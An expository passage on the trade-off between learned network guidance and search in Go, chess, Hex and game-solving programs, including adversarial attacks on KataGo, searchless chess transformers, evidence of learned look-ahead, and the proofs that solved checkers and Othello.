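The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network that guides it. If the policy gave a good move almost no probability, the search would never visit it, the network would never learn it, and the loop could stall. To reduce that risk, the program mixes random noise, weighted at 25%, into the move probabilities for the current position.

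After three days of training on 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. If those games averaged 200 moves, the program ran about nine trillion simulations to produce them.

Silver and colleagues rated this larger network both with and without search. It reached 3055 when it simply played the move with the highest probability, and 5185 with five seconds of search per move. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network without search would win about one game in 211,000 against the same network with search. Nobody has played that many games, and the estimate comes from combining results against opponents of intermediate strength, so at most its order of magnitude can be trusted.

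The raw network's rating of 3055 is also only 89 points below the 3144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which gives it an expected score of 37% against that version. In two years, a single pass through a network had come close to the playing strength of a search run on 176 GPUs.

Search remained useful as the networks' intuition improved. In 2016, search and evaluation added 1,373 Elo points to the bare policy network. In 2017, they added 2,130 to a network that was already some 1,500 points stronger. The comparison is rough because the hardware and the evaluations differ. At the rate of the self-play games, five seconds allow about 20,000 simulations, and probably fewer with the larger network. A search that tried all 250 moves at every position would examine 20,000 positions before finishing its second level.

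AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn them early. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it, and the chase zigzags across the board until it meets the edge or another stone. Nearly every move is forced, so a search has few branches to explore, but a network has to work out how the chase ends in a single pass. The original AlphaGo avoided this weakness because its designers supplied the outcome of ladders as an input.

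### An opponent that plays badly and wins

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, trains by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to find positions that KataGo misjudges. They assumed that an attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights.

The adversary's training differs from ordinary self-play in two ways. The adversary, a much smaller network, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Its tree search also chooses KataGo's moves using KataGo's policy instead of its own. The adversary first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the strongest one with more and more search.

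The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a hand-written restriction on passing, then trained a second adversary using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The second adversary won all of its 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human. It still won 82% of games against a million visits per move and 72% against ten million, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the drop between them could be chance.

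The adversary does not play Go well, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by leading KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate falls only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

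This explains why search helps so little. Tree search corrects the network by following moves until the evaluation changes, but here the evaluation stays wrong until just before the ring is captured. Suppose the last chance to save the ring comes 14 moves before the capture, and KataGo searches with an effective branching factor of 3.2. Then 4,096 visits reach about seven moves ahead, and reaching 14 takes about ten million, some 2,400 times as many. Even then, the policy may direct few of those visits to the saving move, because the network does not detect the threat.

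People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional given that handicap would practically never lose. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

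### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move by using a slightly different ring.

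Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own continued training on hand-made ring positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with KataGo playing 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. The third used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by building up from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had proposed that such a network learns a local test of whether a group is alive, and that this test fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which distant points of the board can influence each other directly.

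All three defences failed against newly trained or retrained adversaries. The table gives the results for ring attacks, including those of Wang and colleagues.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
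| KataGo, May 2023, after some training on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the adversaries' training differs as well as the defences. Still, the transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues think a more likely cause is self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same strength and blind spots.

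They also found an attack that needs no ring. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo plays as if it can capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. After training with 6% of KataGo's computation, this adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. It did less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo's network failed to account for the rule even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

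More search sometimes protected KataGo. Against a version that had gone through nine rounds of defence, one new adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Training the adversary further did not improve its results much beyond that.

### Whether a few visits are enough

A few visits per move seem to be enough to beat people. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play by KataGo at 64 visits per move, enough to look one move ahead at about a quarter of the legal moves in an average position. Wang and colleagues rate KataGo even without search as comparable to a top-100 European player in one passage and as competitive with top professionals in another. Either way, the network has removed almost all of the search that beating a human seemed to require.

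These ratings come from games against opponents who try to play good Go, so they are weak evidence of how a program plays in positions that good players never create. Against an opponent who looks for such positions, 64 visits are far too few, and even ten million may be too few. The first view has some support, since the adversary needed about a million training games to become as effective as it did, and ordinary users and professionals had played KataGo for years without exploiting it. But once somebody has found the attack, a person can learn it from game records.

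The ring attack also doesn't show that Go contains search that no intuition can remove. Novices can learn to defend against the ring after a simple explanation, without reading millions of positions. KataGo lacks a general grasp of when a ring is in danger. Improving the guidance also took much less computation than adding search. With a small change to its training games, KataGo stopped the original adversary at 32 visits per move, whereas without that change it still lost most of the games at ten million visits. But the improvement covered only the rings KataGo had trained on and ones much like them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and in their nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but as of 2024 nobody had shown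 that it does.

The way these programs learn probably accounts for both results. The network learns the conclusions of searches on positions that arise when a strong program plays itself, so it can replace an enormous amount of search on similar positions. Neither side in those games tries to build a ring and capture it, so the network had few searches of that kind to learn from.

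## Chess and Hex: playing without search, and what the training costs

Chess programs, unlike Go programs, reached the top level without a learned evaluation, so chess allows a comparison between an enormous search with crude guidance and a much smaller search with good guidance. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions per second and scored them with a handwritten formula. Twenty years later, DeepMind created AlphaZero by applying the training loop of its Go program AlphaGo Zero to chess. AlphaZero played Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, which still used a handwritten formula at the time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million.

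Each program had a minute per move, enough for AlphaZero to search 4.8 million positions and Stockfish 4.2 billion. A search that tried all 35 moves in every position would complete four levels with AlphaZero's total and six with Stockfish's. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and lost none. Critics objected that DeepMind had used a year-old Stockfish with too little memory and no control over its own thinking time. In a fairer match of 1,000 games, which DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This result implies a lead of only about 50 rating points, though Stockfish needed ten times as much thinking time to match AlphaZero.

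AlphaZero examined 875 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish, but it probably did around a hundred times as much arithmetic. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads in the first match. At three billion cycles per second each, it had about 2,700 cycles per position to generate moves and score them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters. A network of this type uses nearly every parameter once for each of the 64 squares, so one evaluation takes about 1.8 billion multiplications. The hundredfold estimate allows for Stockfish performing several operations in each cycle.

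### Replacing Stockfish's search with a network

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of Stockfish's search a network could learn in advance. (An earlier version of their paper had the bolder title *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.) They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

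They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. The three networks had 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. To play, a network scores each legal move once, about 30 evaluations per move, and picks the one with the highest score. The program never generates the opponent's replies. Memorisation can't explain the results on chess puzzles, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data.

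The table compares these networks with other programs in one tournament. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found every move of the solution.

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved | Time per move (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% | 15 |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% | 32 |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% | 5 |
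| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value function only | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% | 1,501 |

(Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. The times are only roughly comparable, since Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and the networks on AI chips.)

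The largest transformer is 412 Elo points weaker than its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move, which implies an expected score of about 8.5% against it. Leela with 400 simulations is 559 points stronger than the transformer and takes only twice as long, so removing search entirely makes little sense if the only goal is to win.

The two Stockfish rows use the same total time. In the first, Stockfish searches every legal move for 50 milliseconds, including hopeless ones. In the second, it can divide the time unevenly among moves, and it gains 224 points. Skipping bad moves helps that much even when the program searches over a million positions.

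Against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 (in games of a few minutes), which is grandmaster level on that site. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games that a program would play on, because the two groups rarely play each other and so have poorly matched ratings, and because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested any of these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Outside online blitz, they find only one reported set of games, described in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which a Leela network without search won all five games against one human rated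 a little above 2100.

The 2895 rating also involved some search, which was used to finish games that the network had already won. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning. The network therefore can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and may switch between winning plans without completing any. To prevent this, the researchers used Stockfish's search to choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five scored above 99%.

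The network also receives only the current position, so it can't detect that a move will repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. A second hand-written rule corrects for immediate repetitions, but the network still can't plan to avoid them. It also plays badly from unfamiliar starting positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 270-million-parameter network falls towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. The pieces move the same way, so much of what the network learned must depend on the usual arrangement.

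Labeling moves with a longer search did not seem to help. In a smaller experiment with a 9-million-parameter network, puzzle accuracy was 84.0% when Stockfish spent the usual 50 milliseconds labeling each move and 83.3% when it spent ten times as long. At that size, the limit was apparently how much the network could learn from the labels, not the depth of the search behind them.

### Searchless networks up to 2026

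Later networks play better with much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer for Leela that treats each square as a unit and learns which squares matter to one another in the current position. It has 191 million parameters and was trained on games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. When it plays the move its policy ranks highest, its rating is 2374, on a scale where the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues is fixed at 2299. It uses 7.6 billion operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the older network. Comparing the value of every legal move instead raises its rating to 2466 but takes 20 times as much computation.

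Miłosz and colleagues took the same network and measured where it fails. It solves 93.9% of 100,000 Lichess puzzles but only 60.0% of those that rate 2400 or higher. On forced checkmates, its accuracy falls steadily with the length of the win:

| Moves the winner needs | Solved without search | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
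| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column assumes that once the network has played the first move of a mate in five, it faces an average mate in four, then an average mate in three, and so on. On that assumption, the network fails more often on longer mates both because they give it more chances to err and because their first move is harder to find. Even if it played every later move perfectly, it would still miss a quarter of the mates in five by getting the first move wrong.

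In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the network ranked the right move second, so a search that checked only its top two moves would usually consider the solution. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct these near misses by training the network further on games it played against itself without search. After 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of the puzzles, and its success rate on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. The best version gained only about 17 points in playing strength. The training didn't fix any failure where the original network had given the right move a probability below about 0.05. As in AlphaGo Zero, self-play can't easily reinforce a move that the program never tries.

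A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them but was rated about 260 points lower, so puzzle accuracy is an unreliable guide to strength in whole games.

*CHSM8* (2026) adds search to a weak network, the 231-million-parameter ChessLFM. The network rates 1687 against Stockfish when it plays from a single pass. Searching three moves deep raises its rating to 2001 but increases the time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. In the same tests, the transformers of Ruoss and colleagues rate between 2403 and 2584 without search, so better training improved play more than spending about thirty times as long on each move. The ratings depend on the opponents, though. The 136-million-parameter transformer rates higher than the one twice its size in these tests, but it rated lower in the original tournament.

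### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search might still do some searching internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in an earlier Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not, since those seemed most likely to require looking ahead.

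In the first experiment, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, perhaps with one piece removed. They then copied the internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's choice changed, that square held information the network needed. The square the player would move to on the *next* turn, after the opponent's reply, had a large effect. Replacing its values in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the right move, on average, by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The effect of the most important unrelated square was less than a third as large on their logarithmic scale.

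They also found a component that often carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting just one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple program to read the player's move after the immediate one from the network's internal values. It identified the destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they gave it a network with random values.

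This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, but weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line and did not test whether the network compares several lines. They also selected difficult puzzles that the network solved, so the results may not describe its ordinary play.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that the same network solves at an intermediate stage but gets wrong in its final output. They skipped the later layers to see which move the network would have chosen at each stage. Among puzzles that passed filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 such cases. The signs of look-ahead were still there, but the last layers shifted towards safe moves. Since 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, this shift replaced many of them with quieter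 moves. When they pushed the network's internal values away from safety, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value function gave a higher value to the position after the right move than to the position after the move the network played. Trying each candidate move and comparing the resulting values would therefore have corrected most of the errors. This is the smallest possible search, and it relies on information that the network already had but did not use in a single pass.

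### Why the number of layers matters

The layers of a network run in a fixed order, and each can use only results from the layers before it. Everything within a stage of a layer happens in parallel. A transformer with 15 layers, each with two stages, can therefore carry out about 30 sequential steps, whether the position is easy or difficult.

If working out the consequences of one move took two layers, a 15-layer network could follow a line for seven moves. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both players, so the network couldn't calculate it move by move. It could still solve it by recognising a pattern that stands for several moves together, as a human player does with a familiar mate. It could also examine several lines in parallel, but covering every line of nine moves would require examining about 35^9, or 8 × 10^13, lines.

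A search outside the network removes this restriction. If 400 simulations run one after another, each through 15 layers, they form a chain of 6,000 layers, and the results of earlier simulations can redirect later ones. A network with a fixed number of layers could in principle still play well on an 8-by-8 board, because a large enough layer could store an answer for every position, but no feasible network is close to that size.

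Adding layers has not reliably helped. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different depths. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Since the deeper networks had to be narrower, the comparison doesn't show how a network both deep and wide would perform. Sandmann and colleagues skipped the last three layers of a Leela network, and its playing strength fell from 2268 to 1117. The drop probably exaggerates what three layers can compute, because the earlier layers had not been trained to produce a move by themselves.

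### How the strongest engines divide the work

The best engines of 2026 all combine learned evaluation with a large search, but in very different proportions. Stockfish has replaced its handwritten evaluation formula with a small network designed for speed. Moving a piece changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish updates the sums in the first layer instead of recomputing them. It still uses alpha-beta search, with many hand-tuned rules for skipping moves. Leela uses far more computation per position and examines far fewer positions.

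*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a rating list from 19 April 2026 that puts Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. Those ratings imply that Stockfish would score about 77% against Leela. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela, with their new network, beat Stockfish in the final of one knockout tournament and finished ahead of it in two others. These results don't contradict the list, because any two engines play few games against each other in such events.

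With search, the new network made Leela more than 100 points stronger in matches of 2,000 games against the same engine with an older network of nearly equal size. When both networks played from the policy alone, the difference was 278 points. The older network could apparently find some, but not all, of what the better one had learned by searching for it. Learned guidance still improves an engine that already searches as much as its clock allows.

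With seven pieces or fewer on the board, an engine needs neither a network nor a search. Endgame tablebases, which programmers compute by working backwards from the end of the game, list the exact result of every such position. A network, by comparison, may estimate a result very accurately without giving a reliable way to reach it. In one eight-piece endgame from Miłosz and colleagues, only one of 24 legal moves gives checkmate at once. The network rates the position as almost certainly won, but its policy assigns a probability of 68.7% to the mating move and 26.6% to another check. Playing the most probable move would be correct here, but searching each check one move deep would identify the mate with certainty.

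### Hex: a price for training and a price for search

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The board can be any size, and the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used these two facts to measure how the compute needed to play well grows with board size.

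Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest had one neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and rated them in games against one another, with perfect play fixed at zero. Between random play and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training was close to

rating = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · n − 4400,

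where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and n is the length of the board's side. Ten times as much training therefore adds about 510 points. Lengthening the side by one cell takes away 430, and making up for that requires 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much training. From 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, the cost of perfect play rises by a factor of 7^6, or almost 118,000.

This growth is exponential, but far slower than the growth in possible board arrangements. Each cell can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, so a 9-by-9 board has at most 3^81 arrangements. A 10-by-10 board has at most 3^100, over a billion times as many, but needs only seven times the training. Jones trained a nearly perfect 9-by-9 player in just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, an 11-by-11 player would take six days and a 19-by-19 player almost 100,000 years. The second figure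 is unreliable because it extends the trend ten steps beyond the data, but it suggests that amortised search can become impractical too.

Playing strength also depends on how much the program searches during a game. All of Jones's programs searched 64 positions per move in training. He then let them search from 1 to 512 positions per move in play on the largest board, and found that with ten times as much training, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the computation during play. So reducing the search by a factor of k without losing strength takes about k^0.85 times as much training. Going from 512 positions to one would take about 200 times as much.

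The exchange rate compares factors by which training and search computation change, and the absolute amounts differ enormously, so the rate may favor training less than it appears to. Suppose a network takes 500,000 operations per position, Jones's figure for one that can play 9-by-9 Hex perfectly. For simplicity, suppose it stays the same size throughout.

| | Operations in training | Positions searched per move | Operations per move |
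|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10^15 | 150 | 75 million |
| Program B | 10^16 | 10 | 5 million |
| Program C | 7 × 10^16 | 1 | 0.5 million |

All three programs should play about equally well. Program B takes 9 × 10^15 more operations to train than A but saves 70 million per move, so it makes up the difference after about 130 million moves. Program C, which removes the last ten positions per move, takes another 6 × 10^16 operations to train and saves only 4.5 million more per move. It needs over 13 billion moves to make up that difference, about a hundred times as many. Removing most of the search may be worthwhile for a program that thousands of people use, but removing the last ten positions is much harder to justify.

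Jones had expected that the same improvement would take much less computation during play than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He explains the difference by noting that a search only needs to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions that may arise.

Later work supports parts of this. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grows with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a more flexible curve to the effect of search on one of Jones's networks. This fit is useful for prediction, but it doesn't independently test the exchange rate.

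In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times as much search adds about 430 rating points. At chess, AlphaZero's 400 simulations add 693 points to its bare policy, or about 270 for each factor of ten. The same calculation gives about 220 for Leela and 210 for ChessLFM. Search therefore seems to add around half as many points at chess as at Hex, but the comparison is rough because frequent draws compress chess ratings and these programs played different opponents.

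The three transformers of Ruoss and colleagues give a comparable figure for training. The largest has 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, saw the same number of examples, and is 274 points stronger, or about 185 points for each factor of ten in training computation. It also takes 30 times as much computation to run. Using that extra computation for search instead would probably have added at least as many points, without the additional training.

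### What the searchless players saved

At its speed in the 2017 match, Stockfish examines about 1.1 million positions per second on one processor thread. At that rate, the teacher in the experiment by Ruoss and colleagues would examine about 1.6 million positions in its 1.5 seconds per move. Their network made about 30 evaluations instead and was 412 rating points weaker.

Although the network removes nearly all the branching, it does more computation than the search it replaced. In a second and a half, one processor runs about 4.5 billion cycles, or 90 billion operations at a generous 20 per cycle, while the network uses 427 billion. An AI chip can do those operations in parallel and finish sooner. The 2026 Leela network uses 7.6 billion operations per move, so it probably does save computation, but it rates about 340 points below the same teacher, if the two tournaments are comparable.

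Training takes additional computation. Labelling the positions took Stockfish as long as choosing 500 million moves at the speed it used when teaching, enough for one player's side of about 13 million games. That figure excludes the training itself, for which Ruoss and colleagues used 128 AI chips per network. AlphaZero's training took less computation relative to its thinking time. DeepMind generated its training games on 5,000 chips over nine hours, and the finished program played on four. Those 45,000 chip-hours would have let it think for a minute per move through roughly 17,000 games. The resulting program was stronger than the Stockfish of its day, but it still searched 80,000 positions every second.

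## Solved games: search when the answer must be proved

A program can play better than any human without proving how the game would end if both sides played perfectly. Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, was stronger than every human player by 1996, but its creators did not prove that checkers is a draw until 2007. Game researchers call such a proof a solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result from the starting position. A weak solution also gives a strategy that secures that result, and a strong solution gives the result of every position that legal play can reach.

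### The smallest proof of a win

Suppose White can force a win in d moves, counting both sides, and every position offers b moves. As in the twelve-move chess win described earlier, a proof needs only one move for White at each turn but must cover every reply by Black, so it contains about b^(d/2) lines of play. These lines form the certificate, the record that lets somebody else check the result. Proving a draw takes two certificates, one showing that White can avoid losing and one showing that Black can.

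Alpha-beta search needs about the same number of lines at best. Suppose it has shown that move X gives White a draw, and it then finds that Black has a winning reply to move Y. It can drop Y without looking at Black's other replies, because Y is already worse than X. Searching four moves deep in chess means examining 2,449 final positions if the program always tries the best move first, and 1.5 million, the same as without alpha-beta, if it tries the moves in the worst order.

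Guidance can supply that order, and a bad order slows the search without making the result wrong. Suppose the program examines m moves on average to find a winning one at each of White's turns, and settling a wrong move takes as much work as settling the right one. The search then covers about (m × b)^(d/2) lines. For d = 20, that is 1,024 times the minimum if m = 2, and about six times the minimum if m = 1.2. Even perfect guidance, which reduces m to 1, leaves b^(d/2) lines. A program that only has to play well can search fewer lines because it may ignore replies that look bad.

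### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes a computation that began in 1989, stopped for several years and used more than 200 processors at its peak. The team worked backwards from finished games to compute the exact result of all 3.9 × 10^13 positions with ten pieces or fewer. A forward search from the start then only had to reach one of those positions, which happens fairly soon because the rules force players to capture.

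The forward search used Chinook's evaluation function to decide where to work. It first treated any position Chinook scored above some threshold as a win, and any position below the corresponding negative score as a loss. Once it had a proof based on those assumptions, it raised the threshold and proved the positions it could no longer assume. It repeated this until the threshold reached the score of an actual win, when no assumptions were left and the proof no longer depended on the evaluation function.

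Schaeffer and colleagues put the forward search at roughly 10^14 positions. They estimated that a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search without the database would need about 10^21, or 8^(47/2), generously assuming eight choices at each turn without a capture and 47 such turns in a game. That is more than the number of positions in the game, because the formula counts a position again for every order of moves that leads to it. In checkers, storing results and working backwards reduced the search far more than perfect move ordering alone could have.

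The project also gives an unusually direct measure of wasted search. The program that managed the proof sent out 15.1 million positions to be searched separately. Schaeffer and colleagues later removed everything the finished proof didn't need, which left 3.3 million positions. Perfect guidance in choosing positions would therefore have reduced their number by a factor of about 4.6. This figure doesn't include any waste inside the individual searches, and different moves might have led to a smaller proof.

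### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of their own. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) cites estimates of 10^28 possible positions and 10^58 possible games. It reports a weak solution showing that the game is a draw with perfect play by both sides.

Takizawa, a researcher at Preferred Networks, used a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program. Othello starts with 60 empty squares, and he listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares empty and a legal move available, counting symmetrical ones once. He had Edax evaluate each for ten seconds. From these estimates he picked 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw.

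To check each prediction, his program selected positions 14 moves further on, with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched those to the end of the game. (In the 1980s, a program on an early IBM PC could play the last 14 moves perfectly, one of its programmers recalls in Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023).) When an exact result contradicted an estimate, the program recorded it and selected more positions. It finished when the proof no longer depended on any estimate.

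All 2,587 predictions were correct, but confirming them required solving 1.5 billion of the later positions and searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. This search would take about 1,300 years on a single three-gigahertz processor core at the speed Takizawa gives for Edax.

| | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 5 × 10^20 | 10^28 |
| Perfectly ordered alpha-beta, by the b^(d/2) formula | 10^21 | 10^29 |
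| Positions in the forward search | 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Positions solved backwards from the end | 3.9 × 10^13 | None |

The Othello search was also far smaller than the formula predicts, again partly because different orders of moves lead to the same position. The formula also assumes ten choices at every turn, but a player with several good moves can pick one that leaves the opponent few replies.

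Much of the computation went into positions that Edax rated as clearly won for one side. Some took a long time to settle, and Takizawa suggests that the evaluation function makes systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. He concludes that a solver can't skip a position just because the estimated margin is large. The certificate has to cover bad moves as well as good ones, and the bad moves lead to positions where the evaluation is least reliable.

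The Othello proof is still less secure than the checkers proof. Schaeffer and colleagues had parts of their computation verified independently. Yamana (2024) warned in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an article for the Information Processing Society of Japan, that the Othello paper had not been peer reviewed or replicated at the time. Takizawa published his code and raw results, but there still seems to be no full independent replication. He argues, reasonably, that a random hardware error would be very unlikely to change the final result. But a bug in Edax could affect many positions in the same way, so a check with a different program would be more convincing.

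Takizawa's solution guarantees at least a draw, but not that the program will exploit an opponent's mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a stronger kind of solution that does. It covers every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly, and leaves out positions that require mistakes by both. With perfect move ordering, finding it requires examining at most on the order of d × b^(d/2) positions. In Connect Four, when the search was given exact values so that it could try the best moves first, such a solution was about 9,000 times smaller than a strong solution. Takizawa has also computed a semi-strong solution for Othello on a 6-by-6 board, where an attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after four trillion.

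### Networks that predict the size of a proof

A network trained to win is not ideal for solving a game. If two moves both win, AlphaZero's value function rates them about equally, even if one win takes a thousand positions to prove and the other a billion. *AlphaZero-based Proof Cost Network to Aid Game Solving* (Wu, Shih and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a network to estimate the logarithm of the number of positions a solver must examine to settle a given position. In self-play, the player trying to prove a win prefers moves with a low estimate, and the opponent prefers moves with a high one. Wu and colleagues found that solvers guided by proof cost networks solved more problems in 15-by-15 Gomoku (five in a row) and in a variant of Go than solvers guided by AlphaZero networks.

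The chance of winning still matters, because a short search doesn't prove a win if the move turns out to lose. Suppose move A has a 90% chance of being a win and takes a billion positions to settle, while move B has a 60% chance and takes a million. Starting with A requires searching about a billion positions on average. Starting with B requires searching a million, plus a 40% chance of having to search A as well, for an average of about 400 million. *Expected Work Search* (2024) combines estimates of win probability and search size in a similar way.

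In the Go variant killall-Go, Black wins only by capturing every white stone. On the 7-by-7 board, Black places two stones on the first turn to make up for this. Many experts believe that White wins, but proving it means finding an answer to every black attack, including the foolish ones. Self-play rarely produces foolish attacks, so a network trained that way often misjudges them, just as KataGo misjudged rings that nobody had tried to build.

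*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by continuing to train the network during the proof. Most of the hardware ran the search, while one graphics card played training games from positions the search had recently reached and produced an updated network about every two minutes. The network did not need to stay accurate on parts of the game the solver had already settled, because the search tree kept those results.

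They compared this with a solver whose network stayed fixed, giving each nine graphics cards. On 16 openings, the fixed network needed 62.1 billion positions and 11.8 days in total, while the updated one needed 13.5 billion positions (22%) and 2.8 days (24%). The largest gain was on an opening whose solving time fell from 39.5 hours to 6.2. A few of the easiest openings took slightly longer because they were solved before the extra training could help.

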